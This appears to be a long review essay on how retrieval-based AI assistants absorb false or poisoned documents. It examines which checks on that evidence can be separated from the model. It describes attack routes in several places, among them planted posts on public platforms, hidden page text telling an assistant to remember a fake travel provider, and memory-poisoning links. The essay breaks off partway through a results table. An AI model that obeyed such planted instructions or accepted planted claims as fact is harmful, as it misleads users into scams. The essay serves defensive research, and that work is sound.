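# Checking retrieved evidence before a language model relies on it: what can be separated from the model, and what splitting the work among agents changes

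## How systems answer from retrieved documents, and how false material gets in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. Developers use it because a model's training data stops at some date and does not include a company's private files. AI search services such as Perplexity work this way, as do Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results) and many assistants that companies run for their own staff. A model can read and cite a page correctly and still give a wrong answer because the page is wrong.

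### From the question to the answer

In an example based on one in Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 post for the security firm Forcepoint, a company provides a travel assistant for its employees. The assistant's corpus, the collection of documents it can retrieve from, contains the company's travel pages. Nine pages on disrupted trips direct travellers to the Corporate Travel Portal, the company's booking service. A tenth directs them to ABC Travel Support, which has no contract with the company. An employee at an airport tells the assistant that the airline has cancelled her flight and asks whom to contact.

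The system then answers a question in four steps. First, it rewrites the question as a search query. Second, a retriever scores the documents in the corpus against that query and returns the closest matches. Third, a reranker reorders the matches by relevance and sometimes by signs of credibility. Finally, the answering model, a language model, receives the question with the remaining passages and writes the final answer. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in commercial AI search. The test system in *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) picked ten passages of about 100 words each from some 2.68 million Wikipedia passages.

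The retriever's score measures how similar a page is to the query, not whether it is true. The tenth page is about cancelled flights and booking contacts, so it scores about as well as the other nine, and better if its writer had that question in mind. As Korn points out, the plain pipeline also has no later step that looks for contradictions. Any weighing of the ten pages happens within a single call to the answering model.

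A verification layer is a set of checks between retrieval and that call. For the travel assistant, it could look up who last edited the tenth page, search for ABC Travel Support in the purchasing department's list of suppliers, or compare the page with the other nine. Some of these checks are simple look-ups, while others need their own language model. With prompt governance, the company instead controls the assistant through written instructions to the model ("rely only on official company sources") and rules about who may write and approve them.

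Many newer systems also replace the single pass with an agent, a program in which a language model chooses the next step. Korn's agentic version could search again with different wording, open a specific document, and stop when the model judged the evidence sufficient. A multi-agent system divides the work among several such programs, which pass text to one another. In MADAM-RAG, one of the designs Korn tested, each retrieved document goes to its own agent, the agents debate over several rounds, and an aggregator writes the answer. On the travel question, one agent would have the page about ABC Travel Support, and the other nine would each have a page about the portal.

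### Routes of contamination

Contamination here means false, outdated or misleading material in the corpus, whether intended or not. The tenth page could have come about in different ways, and a check that works for one may not work for another.

An employee may have typed the wrong supplier, or ABC Travel Support may have had the contract until last year and nobody took the page down. Either way, the page's origin is sound, since it sits on the company's own server under an authorised author's name and no one has tampered with it. Korn uses plainly written contradictory passages partly as a rough proxy for such everyday errors. The proxy is rough because a passage composed to contradict a known answer differs from a page that was true when someone wrote it.

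A company can at least decide what goes on its travel pages. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes how a service can trust a curated corpus that doesn't cover every question, or search the open web and find something on almost anything, but of uneven quality.

Copying is a large part of the problem on the open web. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, who works in search optimisation, describes asking Perplexity for industry news and being told about a September 2025 Google ranking update that never happened. Both of its citations led to machine-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray's theory is that one generated article invents a detail, automated sites scrape and reword it, and soon several pages can be cited for it. She did not trace the copying from site to site, so this remains a theory.

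Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real queries on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that about 16% of the cited sources were AI-generated. They relied on an automatic detector to identify these sources, and 27.1% of the cited addresses yielded no text to classify, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises an audit by Kakimov and colleagues, which found that on queries about matters such as health and money, Google's AI Overviews cited machine-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after controlling for search rank. Machine-written text is not necessarily false, and these audits do not measure how much of it is wrong.

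Poisoned documents are planted to make the system give a chosen wrong answer. Research on them goes back to PoisonedRAG (2024). According to Korn, Zou and colleagues added five crafted passages per question to a corpus, had the retriever return five passages, and obtained the planted answer more than 90% of the time. Such experiments assume that the attacker can write directly into the corpus. Liu and colleagues instead opened ordinary accounts on public platforms and posted articles about a concept they had invented. Within seven days, eight of the ten Chinese and English AI search services they monitored had cited the posts.

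The platform a post appeared on mattered more than the number of posts. Articles on platforms that AI search services already cited often turned up sooner than matched articles elsewhere, while a self-hosted blog with 40 posts remained uncited after a week. Of the 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tested, 15 had only low or medium barriers to opening an account and publishing a first post. They also paid a marketing firm $14 to spread a made-up research topic. The firm had posts up on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited one of them within the hour. An invented topic is an easy case, though, because no genuine page competes with the planted one, and Liu and colleagues expressly do not claim that this method can reliably steer arbitrary answers.

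False material can also enter through an assistant's memory. Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, and these notes form a corpus that the system writes itself. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Most of the links were behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has stored a whole site as authoritative may give strangers' comments there the same weight as the site's own content.

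The figure is the number of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many users clicked or how many memories were retained, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

Faizan's demonstration shows how a stored entry could later mislead a user. An assistant with a browser opens a web page of travel advice. Near the bottom, hidden text names ABC Travel Support as the official emergency provider and includes an instruction to remember this. The program that converts the page to plain text keeps both the visible and hidden passages, and the assistant saves the claim. A month later, it recommends the false provider to a user with a cancelled flight. The script published with the post does not use a language model. It picks out the planted sentences with fixed text patterns and retrieves them by keyword match, so it illustrates the mechanism without testing any product. TechRadar's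 *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* states that the attack has already worked on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Faizan's post does not show this.

A related attack called MINJA, which plants false records through ordinary queries without access to the memory store, has been tested. TechRadar reports that more than 95% of injections were stored and more than 70% of attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Those models are now old, and a January 2026 paper on health-record agents argues that the test conditions were idealised. Faizan's proposed remedy, giving each memory a risk score before the system stores it, is another rule for admitting documents.

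### False claims and hidden instructions

The hidden text in Faizan's example contains both an order (remember this) and a claim (ABC Travel Support is the official provider). Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for an order that an attacker plants in a document for the model to obey. For a false claim to work, the model only has to accept it as evidence.

Without the order, the hidden text is a sentence of exactly the same form as the true one on the company's other nine pages, which also name an official provider, so a filter that looks for commands would find nothing. The protections Microsoft lists for its assistants include detecting known injection patterns and separating the user's instructions from outside content. Both are sensible against orders, but separating instructions from content means having the model treat a retrieved page as information rather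 than as a command. The false claim is already presented as information, so even a perfect defence against injection would leave the employee with the wrong phone number.

Liu and colleagues kept to this distinction in their experiment by writing their posts as normal evidence, with no instructions to a model. The security company Aurascape made the same point about fraudulent airline hotlines it had found in answers from Perplexity and Google. "This is not a jailbreak," said its lead researcher, Qi Deng; attackers were changing the web content that the systems read.

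### Contamination in deployed assistants

The invented travel assistant most closely resembles real cases involving airline hotlines. The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reports the case of a reader, Marcia Hannon, who called a number that Google displayed for Swiss International Air Lines. The man who answered charged her card $4,500, and American Express flagged the charge as suspicious. Hannon had not noted which page the number came from. When the site's consumer advocate repeated such searches, Google's AI Mode offered a "Primary US escalation line" for Swiss taken from the hacked website of a fertility clinic. Other false numbers came from documents that fraudsters had uploaded to the sites of universities and of a US government health office.

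The hijacked pages were on .edu and .gov addresses, so a check that favours reputable domains would have promoted them. In a search about Royal Caribbean cruises, retrieval had found the genuine number, but AI Mode showed the false one next to it.

In Norway, the broadcaster NRK found three fraudulent phone numbers that scammers had spread through fake websites and Instagram so that AI answers would include them. Telephone companies logged over 5,000 calls to these numbers from 1 September, and more than 900 lasted over ten minutes, according to Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support*. The logs do not record whether callers found the numbers in an AI answer, an ordinary search or a social media post. The number of victims is also unknown, and MojaNorwegia's *Fake airline hotlines* reports that the airlines SAS and Norwegian declined to give NRK a figure.

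Researchers in Israel detected similar campaigns against 374 brands, many of them airlines and travel platforms. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that Google classed their report as outside the scope of its bug bounty, and that OpenAI closed it as not reproducible. Such results are hard to reproduce. When Gizmodo retested Aurascape's finding, it got no false number, and Perplexity's answer warned against unofficial ones. Because answers change from one run to the next and companies patch the examples that reach the press, a failed retest is only weak evidence against the original finding. Screenshots are also a poor guide to how often false answers appear.

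Results from a fixed set of questions are better than the fraud cases suggest. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions about recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time on average, and left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results left it unchallenged more often than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk it in most cases. Google disputed the method, arguing that many answers NPR had marked as failures gave useful context.

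The corpus probably explains part of the gap between propaganda and phone numbers. Journalists had covered the events in NPR's questions, so a retriever could find genuine reports. Hardly anyone writes about an airline's escalation line except the people who invented it. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, call such a topic a data void, meaning that so little exists on it that whoever fills it becomes the leading source. Publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that models will answer correctly either. When the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) asked about false claims in circulation, several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own articles on them.

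Ferentinos and colleagues recommend several remedies, including retrieval from a "verified" knowledge base and specialised multi-agent systems. The first assumes that someone or something can do the verifying. If the same language model does it, reading the same ten pages, it may make the same mistake. Can the check be separated from the model that reads the evidence and writes the answer? The second remedy assumes that dividing the work among several agents helps. Does it, or do the agents only pass the false claim to one another?

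## Which checks can be made outside the language model

When a company verifies the ten travel pages, it may be checking any of five things: whether each page is authentic and unaltered, whether it is current and applies to this traveller, what it claims, whether those claims support an answer to the traveller's question, and whether that answer is true. Ordinary software can settle some of these before anyone asks the assistant a question, but others need information that the ten pages do not contain.

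| Question | Without a language model? | Without the user's question? | Without information from outside the corpus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it authentic and unaltered? | Yes | Yes | No, it takes a trusted key or an earlier record |
| Is it current and applicable? | Current: yes, with a record of replacements. Applicable: only if page and user carry matching labels | Current: yes. Applicable: no | Only if the corpus contains the newer document |
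| What does it claim? | Only for forms and other structured data | Yes, though the question helps | Yes |
| Does it support an answer? | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Is it true? | Yes, if a trusted record covers the claim | Yes | No |

Authenticity is the easiest check to hand to ordinary software. When a publisher releases a file, a program computes a hash from it, a short string that changes if even one letter of the file does. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can later check that the signature is valid and the file is unchanged. C2PA, a coalition that develops an open standard for recording the history of digital media, uses this method. The software doesn't need to understand the text, but it does need a list of signers the company trusts. C2PA's explainer warns that provenance, the record of where something came from and who changed it,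 cannot by itself show whether the content is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a web standard for digital certificates, likewise says that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". If an authorised employee typed the wrong supplier into the tenth page, its signature would still be valid.

A program can also check whether a page is current if someone keeps a record of which document replaced which. The page's date is not enough, because it shows when the page was written, not when, for example, a contract it describes ended. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compared such a look-up with LLM judges, which are large language models that developers use to assess texts or answers. The judges were given both the old and the new document, but they caught fewer outdated documents when they were also told, truthfully, that the record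 listed no replacement. A look-up would miss those documents too, but a judge that can read both versions should do better.

Whether a current page applies depends on the traveller. A page for staff in Norway may be up to date but wrong for an employee in Canada. If the page and the employee's profile both have a country field, software can compare the two fields. Otherwise, the check requires reading the text.

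Extracting a page's claims usually takes a language model, unless they are in labelled fields, such as "provider" on a form. The model can change the meaning as it extracts. *FACTWASH* (2026) looked at memory entries in which an AI rewrite had restated hearsay as fact, and asked an LLM judge whether each entry would mislead a later reader. On the output of a real extraction program, the judge missed 14 of the 20 entries that a human labeller had flagged. According to its explanations, it had checked whether the core fact survived. Such a check could pass a rewrite that changes "ABC Travel Support may take over emergencies" to "ABC Travel Support handles emergencies".

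Claim extraction works better in practice when the extractor sees the question, though a company could in principle extract the claims from all its pages before any question arrives. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model, the extractor, reduces the retrieved documents to short claims. On a set of scientific claims, the system at first answered only 14% of questions when the documents were clean. Three changes to its prompts, including showing the extractor the question, raised this to 74%.

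Whether the claims support an answer depends on what the user asked. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a set of passages as sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is wrong. A sufficiency check doesn't need a candidate answer, unlike an entailment check, which tests whether a text supports a given claim, contradicts it or does neither. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 human-labelled examples.

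The tenth page is sufficient on its own by this test because it names a company to call, but the ten pages together are not, because Joren and colleagues count contradictory passages as insufficient unless something in them settles the conflict. Sufficiency is harder to judge for open-ended questions. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) tested a method that names the missing information and then verifies that it is missing. The method gained more than ten points on several sets of inferential questions but did much worse than a simple prompt on two other sets, partly because sufficiency is subjective.

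Checking whether something is true may not require a language model. A program can look up ABC Travel Support in the purchasing department's list of suppliers, and it can do so the night before the flight. But the list is not among the travel pages, and reading those pages cannot replace it. *PAGR* (2026), a mathematical framework for retrieval, states, "A retrieval system cannot mathematically manufacture truth from text." Such a system treats whatever its admission rule accepts as established fact, whether the rule requires a signed database record, a curator's approval or agreement among sources. A rule that uses the supplier list therefore depends on someone keeping the list accurate.

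### A separate step, a separate model or separate information

The company could add a checking step after retrieval, in which the program asks the model to find any of the ten pages that look wrong before asking for the answer. The same model would then read the same pages twice. The company could instead use another developer's model for the checking step. The step and the model would then both be separate, but the second model would still have only the ten pages, none of which shows who really holds the contract. The supplier list does show this, and the program could put it into the answering model's prompt beside the pages without adding a step or a second model.

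*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind. Let C stand for whether an answer is correct, and Z for all the evidence that the verifiers can see. Each verifier computes its verdict from Z, perhaps with some randomness, so

I(C; verdicts) ≤ I(C; Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. No chain of verifiers, however long, can therefore decide more reliably than the best possible decision from Z itself. That still leaves a use for a second reader, because actual models fall short of the best possible decision. A second model may notice that nine pages contradict the tenth when the first model did not. It cannot help if all ten agree on the wrong supplier. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) finds a similar limit for critics that share the same blind spots, and lists new evidence sources, tools and human expertise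 among the ways past it.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) reports an experiment close to the case of ten agreeing pages. LLM judges had to decide whether 160 claims about invented people were true. In the experiment's made-up world, 80 were true and 80 were false. The judges accepted at most 1% of the false claims when they had no report to read, but they accepted false and true claims at nearly the same rates once they had reports. The judges were separate models whose only task was checking, but their training could not have taught them anything about invented people. A public model is similarly unlikely to have learned ABC Travel Support's contracts in training.

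On public facts, a model's memory does count as separate information. Yu and colleagues planted several documents that supported one another, and had their auditing model also judge from its training whether each claim was plausible. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of questions on which the system endorsed the planted answer. On scientific claims it fell from 46.9% to 26.5%, which is useful but still leaves over a quarter of the questions with the wrong answer.

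*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested outside evidence in a system that decides which claims from a stream a language model should learn. When an LLM judge alone made the decision, 21 to 23 of every 1,000 learned claims were lies, depending on the judge. The full system let claims with source evidence bypass the judge and also tested claims against the model's existing knowledge. Its rate was 5 to 9 lies per 1,000, and the judge had approved all of them. Because the full system made both changes, the lower rate can't be attributed to the evidence route alone. That route also let in many more true updates, which by itself lowers the proportion of lies.

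The added information helps only if it is the right information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of judges that look for errors in generated answers, concludes that the information a judge receives matters more than the choice of judge. A small entailment model given the source text and a structured layout of claims and evidence found 92.7% of the errors, while a language model that also had the source found 91.5%. But a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

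### Inspecting a passage without being influenced by it

If the company does use a language model for the checking step, that model has to read the false page. Yu and colleagues argue that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cannot inspect a passage without being influenced by it. They base this on attention, the operation by which a transformer combines the parts of its input.

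A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and updates a list of numbers for each token layer by layer. To update one token's numbers, it scores that token and every earlier one for relevance and converts the scores into weights. As *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains, the weights are never negative and add up to one, and the model uses them to take a weighted sum of what the tokens contribute. While the assistant writes its answer, the tokens it scores include those in "ABC Travel Support" on the tenth page.

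Yu and colleagues argue that to judge whether a token is suspicious, the model must compute attention scores that involve it. This lets some of the token's content into the numbers at later positions, and it spreads as the next layers build on those numbers. They conclude that an instruction such as "ignore doubtful pages" may shrink the attention weights on the tenth page but cannot guarantee that they are zero. They call this an informal observation, not a theorem, and write that a proof would have to rule out every possible instruction and every possible pattern of weights.

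This argument is right about guarantees, but it establishes less than its term for the effect, "contamination", suggests. A weight above zero can still be tiny. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) shows that training can concentrate attention on very few tokens, in the extreme case on one, so that the rest have almost no effect on the output. Even a large weight may have little effect, because the model multiplies it by the token's contribution, which may be close to zero. The proof in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) relies on such a token.

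A retrieved document can also influence the model without changing its answer. When Yu and colleagues tested a system without defences, the model endorsed the planted answer in 62% of cases on scientific claims but in only 8.2% on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search queries. The rates differed even though attention works the same way in both. In one case, the planted document assigned a type of plant cell to the wrong tissue, and the model still named the right one. A model that rejects a tenth page because it contradicts the other nine has also been influenced by that page's content, and it could not check the page otherwise.

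Yu and colleagues also point out that instructing the model to look for contradictions lowered the attack success rate but not to zero. This result fits their argument, though it would also occur if the model reasoned badly about contradictions.

*ProvenAI* (2026) notes that a system can retrieve only authentic documents and cite only passages it retrieved, yet still give an answer shaped by passages it did not cite.

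The argument applies as much to a model that does the checking as to the model that writes the answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes a result by Kapetanovic and colleagues, who found that judges shown earlier scores for a text moved towards those scores, and that an instruction to disregard them did not remove the effect. Yu and colleagues' system keeps the raw text away from the model that writes the answer, but its extractor is also a language model and reads the raw pages, so the extractor can still be influenced.

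### Semantic laundering

After a model checks the pages, its verdict goes back to the assistant, which may treat it as a fact. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines semantic laundering by four conditions: a claim starts with weak support, it passes through a boundary such as a tool call, the system then treats the output as strongly supported, and no new observation or validated rule of inference, such as a mathematical derivation, justifies the change.

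Suppose the company gives the travel assistant a tool called "supplier check". The tool is a second language model that reads the same ten pages and replies that ABC Travel Support is the official provider. The software records this reply as a tool result, in the same format as a reply from the purchasing database. The claim now looks like the result of a check, although its only source is the tenth page.

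Romanchuk and Bondar propose that developers label each tool by what it can contribute. Observers, such as database queries and sensors, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting, only transform observations. Generators, which include every language model, produce proposals, which the system should never record as observations, however good the model is. They argue that a stronger validator would not help, because it adds no observation either. Their argument is about architecture, and they offer no measurements.

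The labels would not have stopped the false page. Retrieval is a kind of database query, so the tenth page would be labeled as coming from an observer. But the system has observed only that the page contains a sentence about ABC Travel Support, not whether that sentence is true. The rule for generators also looks too strict, because Yu and colleagues' auditing model caught some false claims from memory. A model's verdict can count as some evidence, as long as the system does not treat it as if the model had consulted a record.

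*EA-Graph* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, takes roughly this middle course. It grades evidence as unknown, partial or proven, and nothing a model proposes can enter as proven. A conclusion receives the weakest grade in its chain of support. The system records freshness separately and refuses any query that depends on a stale fact, however strong the evidence for it was.

### True statements and wrong conclusions

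Even if every statement that reaches the assistant is authentic, current and true, its answer can still be wrong. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding one sentence, while leaving the original evidence in place, could turn a model's right answer into a wrong one.

The researchers used 1,000 biomedical questions, each with the abstract of a study, and 1,000 pieces of code, half of which had a security flaw. Eighteen models first answered without interference. Where a model was right, an attacking model, GPT-5.6 Luna, looked for an unstated link between the evidence and the conclusion, then wrote up to ten sentences that cast doubt on that link. Each sentence was supposed to be supported by the source and to state no verdict. The researchers added the sentences one at a time and counted the attack as a success if any of them produced a wrong answer.

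One piece of code had a flaw that let an attacker inject content into a web page. The added note correctly stated that a write to memory stayed within its bounds, which is a different safety property. The model classified the code as vulnerable with a confidence of 0.93 before the note was added, and as safe with a confidence of 0.98 afterward.

On average, the attack overturned 54.9% of correct answers from the eight proprietary models and 80.0% from the ten open-weight ones. Hu and colleagues also had the attacker commit to one sentence without seeing how the target would respond. For the ten models tested this way, the success rate ranged from 20.5% to 83.1% across models and tasks.

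The 80% figure needs care because many of the open-weight models' correct answers on the code task were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. Those models averaged 54.4% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The medical results are better evidence. The proprietary models began with 71.4% accuracy, and the attack overturned 57.8% of their correct answers. The open-weight models began with 64.9% accuracy, and the attack overturned 66.8% of theirs.

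Repeated attempts inflate the rates as well. In a smaller test on 200 questions, with Luna as the target and three attempts at each question, the targeted sentence overturned 46% of correct answers. A doubt about a side issue overturned 24%, and a neutral restatement of the evidence overturned 19.5%. So a fair part of the effect comes from asking again with any extra sentence. On code alone, the gap between the targeted sentence and the restatement (37% against 28%) could be due to chance.

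Checking the added sentences exposed few of them. Hu and colleagues took each sentence that had fooled Luna and had Luna compare it with the source, then look for a suspicious item in the evidence in a separate call. Of these sentences, 83.1% in medicine and 90.9% in code passed the comparison and were not identified as suspicious. Another judge might have been stricter, because the same model wrote and judged the sentences. Luna also rejected 52 of the 438 successful medical sentences as unsupported, so not every attack used a true statement.

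Checking each claim separately misses errors in the step from the claims to the conclusion. For example, a travel assistant might read a true note that nobody has revised a portal's cancellation page since last year, and decide that the portal no longer handles cancellations. Any look-up would confirm the note. To catch the mistake, a check would have to assess whether the page's age is a reason to send the traveller elsewhere.

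Letting models discuss the altered evidence did not reduce their errors. Hu and colleagues gave the evidence to teams of three models, which saw one another's answers and reasons before a final vote. The researchers picked 464 cases so that half the teams began with the wrong answer. Of the 232 teams that began with the right answer, 55 ended with the wrong one, while 11 of the other 232 ended with the right one. The error rate therefore rose from 50.0% to 59.5%. Although the models were separate, none had information that the others lacked. Hu and colleagues did not test models that reconsidered alone, so the discussion itself may not have caused the increase.

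Checking each piece of evidence separately can also reject a correct conclusion. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) proves this for a verifier that scores each piece alone and uses the highest score. If two pieces support a claim only in combination, and each scores too low alone, the verifier rejects the claim. For example, one travel page might state that all business trips go through the portal, and another that training courses count as business trips. Neither page alone supports the conclusion that training courses go through the portal.

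### What the verifier never receives

All the checks on retrieved pages start from what the retriever returned. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that a verifier cannot detect what is missing from the material it receives. Yin distinguishes correctness (every proposed answer satisfies the condition) from completeness (no answer that satisfies it is missing). In one test, a system proposed a = 2 for a maths problem whose full answer was 0 and 2. The verifier substituted 2 into the problem, found that it worked and accepted the answer. Repeating this check would never have found the 0. A different check found it by solving the equation and comparing all the solutions with the proposed one.

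That remedy works only for problems that a program can solve completely, and Yin argues that open questions about the world are not such problems. Suppose the portal's emergency number changed last week and the retriever ranked the notice eleventh. Every check on the ten retrieved pages could pass, and the employee would still get the old number. The company can do something like Yin's second check on its supplier list, by asking for every firm with an emergency travel contract instead of whether one given firm is there. The result will include every such firm on the list, but not a contract that nobody entered.

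If none of the ten pages named anyone to call, a sufficiency check like the one Joren and colleagues describe could detect the omission. Leaving out the notice in eleventh place creates no such gap, because the ten pages already supply an answer.

LLM judges can also fail to act on missing context even when they have a verdict for it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) told LLM judges to answer "conflicting" when the evidence was mixed or when a claim was literally true but left out important context. The judges chose verdicts that take neither side less often than instructed.

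Yin's paper is mainly conceptual, but its experiment on maths problems suggests that adding checks can make results worse. The language model alone solved all 20 problems in each of three runs. With verification steps around it, the system solved 16, 15 and 13. The verifier had passed all 42 of its tests, but the model sometimes broke a problem into the wrong parts, and the verifier then checked those parts as given.

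## Instructing the model to distrust its sources

The easiest way for the company to deal with the tenth travel page is to add a sentence to the assistant's prompt warning that retrieved pages may be wrong. This adds a few tokens per question, needs no extra model call and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged. It is the simplest form of prompt governance, and in some experiments it has restored a good part of the accuracy lost to false documents.

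### What one sentence gains

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a one-sentence warning on three open-weight models, with questions on common sense, general knowledge and everyday morality. Three copies of a model discussed each question after some or all of them had read a passage that a language model had written to support a wrong answer. The warning told every agent that any extra information might be unreliable, and to check it against its own knowledge and the task before relying on it.

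When all three agents had read the false passage, the sentence clearly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The gain was as much as 18 percentage points when the agents voted, and 28 points when the last speaker's answer counted. This recovered only part of the 14 to 47 points lost to the false passage. When only one agent had read it, the sentence helped in fewer cases, by 6 to 10 points, since the other two could often outvote the misled agent.

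A warning might also make a model reject good evidence. Becker and colleagues checked for this by adding the warning when the passage was true and when there was no passage. Under voting, accuracy changed by between −0.06 and +0.03, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is the best argument for including the warning by default, because the company doesn't need to know in advance which pages are bad. But each sample had only 98 to 148 questions, so the test could have missed a small loss. For most questions, the true passage also supported an answer the model would have given anyway, whereas a company uses retrieval largely so that true pages can correct what the model remembers.

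The effect of such an instruction depends on the model. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, gave older models multiple-choice questions and a document arguing for a wrong option. They counted how often a model that could answer correctly switched to the wrong option. Telling the model to use its own knowledge if the document appeared wrong cut this rate by 69.1 points for GPT-4o and 20.1 for GPT-4o mini. (The text gives these figures as percentage points, but a figure caption calls them percentage changes.) The rate hardly changed for four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Han and colleagues suggest that the proprietary models follow system prompts more strictly. Openness probably doesn't explain the small models' results, because the open-weight models that Becker and colleagues tested,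 two of which have 70 and 120 billion parameters, did respond to a warning.

Both warnings direct the model back to its own knowledge, and both experiments used questions that models can often answer correctly from that knowledge. Han and colleagues took their questions from a set that GPT-4 could easily answer without any document. The travel assistant has no such knowledge of the company's contracts.

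### Noticing a contradiction without acting on it

Yu and colleagues compared two prompting methods that tell the model more specifically what to look for. They used 100 questions, half scientific claims and half ordinary search queries, with planted documents. One method told the model to check the documents for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and lean towards "I don't know" when documents conflicted. The other used two calls. The model first classified the whole set of documents as dangerous or safe, then answered from the documents if they were safe and from its own memory if they were not.

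| Prompt | Attack success rate | "I don't know" on poisoned questions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34% | 0% |
| Look for contradictions | 24% | 82% |
| Two-stage danger check | 10% | 36% |

The drop from 34% to 24% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to ten questions and the undefended system's results varied nearly as much between experiments. That system endorsed 54% of the planted scientific claims in this experiment and 62% in Yu and colleagues' main test. This variation is too small to explain the danger check's result.

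The contradiction prompt also made the model decline most of the poisoned questions. Yu and colleagues report that it refused even when clean documents supported an answer. On the travel question, a model this cautious might give the employee at the airport no number, even though nine pages have the right one. That is better than sending her to ABC Travel Support, but a company that counted only wrong answers would overlook these refusals. The exact figures need some caution because the two percentages for this prompt add up to 106%. Some answers must have counted both as "I don't know" and as endorsing the false claim, although the judging rules treat a refusal as a rejection.

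In the remaining 24%, the model's written reasoning noted contradictions, but its answer still endorsed the planted claim. Yu and colleagues call this a "monitoring-control gap". A prompt can ask the model to note contradictions and take them into account, but nothing in the program makes the answer follow from what the model noted. The model may write that two documents disagree and then choose the wrong one, perhaps because that document is more detailed or answers the question more directly. The danger check gives the model less opportunity to do this, because the verdict from the first call determines how the second call is supposed to answer. This may be why the danger check did better, though it also used twice as many model calls and could answer from memory.

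Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, they paired 203 clinical questions with reports of real trials, then replaced the treatment in both the questions and the reports with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The nine models could answer "uncertain". Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, the replacements raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Asking the model to act as an experienced clinician and reviewer made no difference.

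In many of these cases the model showed no sign of noticing a problem, and in others it noticed the problem but explained it away. One model, reading about a trial of SIM cards, reasoned that the term might mean a flat and possibly absorbable material. To separate noticing a problem from acting on it, Mo and colleagues had another model flag implausible or dangerous evidence, then gave the flags to two small models along with the trial reports. The small models' reasoning then showed more awareness of the problem and their answers became slightly more uncertain, but they still tended to accept the evidence.

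Accepting the evidence was not always a clear mistake, because the questions were about what the studies showed, and a model that reports the result of an absurd study has in a sense done what was asked. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between faithfulness to the evidence and safety is unclear. A prompt can move that boundary by telling the model which of the two the company wants, and the sceptical prompt moved it slightly.

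### Telling an agent to check the records

In the experiments so far, the model was given its documents. An agent that does its own searching can also respond to a warning by looking for more evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, tests this with questions whose answers are not stated in any single genuine document. In one task, the agent has to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can work out the answer, Brindle Components, by combining vendor lists, certificate entries and delivery records, and the corpus contains two separate sets of records that lead to it. *DRNOISE* then adds one document, a short trade-press review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

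That one summary sharply reduced most agents' accuracy. Four models that did well on the original corpus lost between 66 and 88 percentage points, with DeepSeek V4 Flash falling from 88.7% to 1.0%. The genuine records were still in the corpus, and in a run with GPT-5.4 the agent retrieved at least one of them on every task. But it searched 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1, and collected a complete set of records on 16 tasks instead of 45.

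*DRNOISE* then tested three instructions on GPT-5.4, each added to the end of the prompt. Without the false summaries, the agent had solved 81 of the 100 tasks. The last column below gives the share of those 81 tasks on which the agent adopted the summary's wrong answer.

| Added instruction | Correct answers out of 100 | Adopted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
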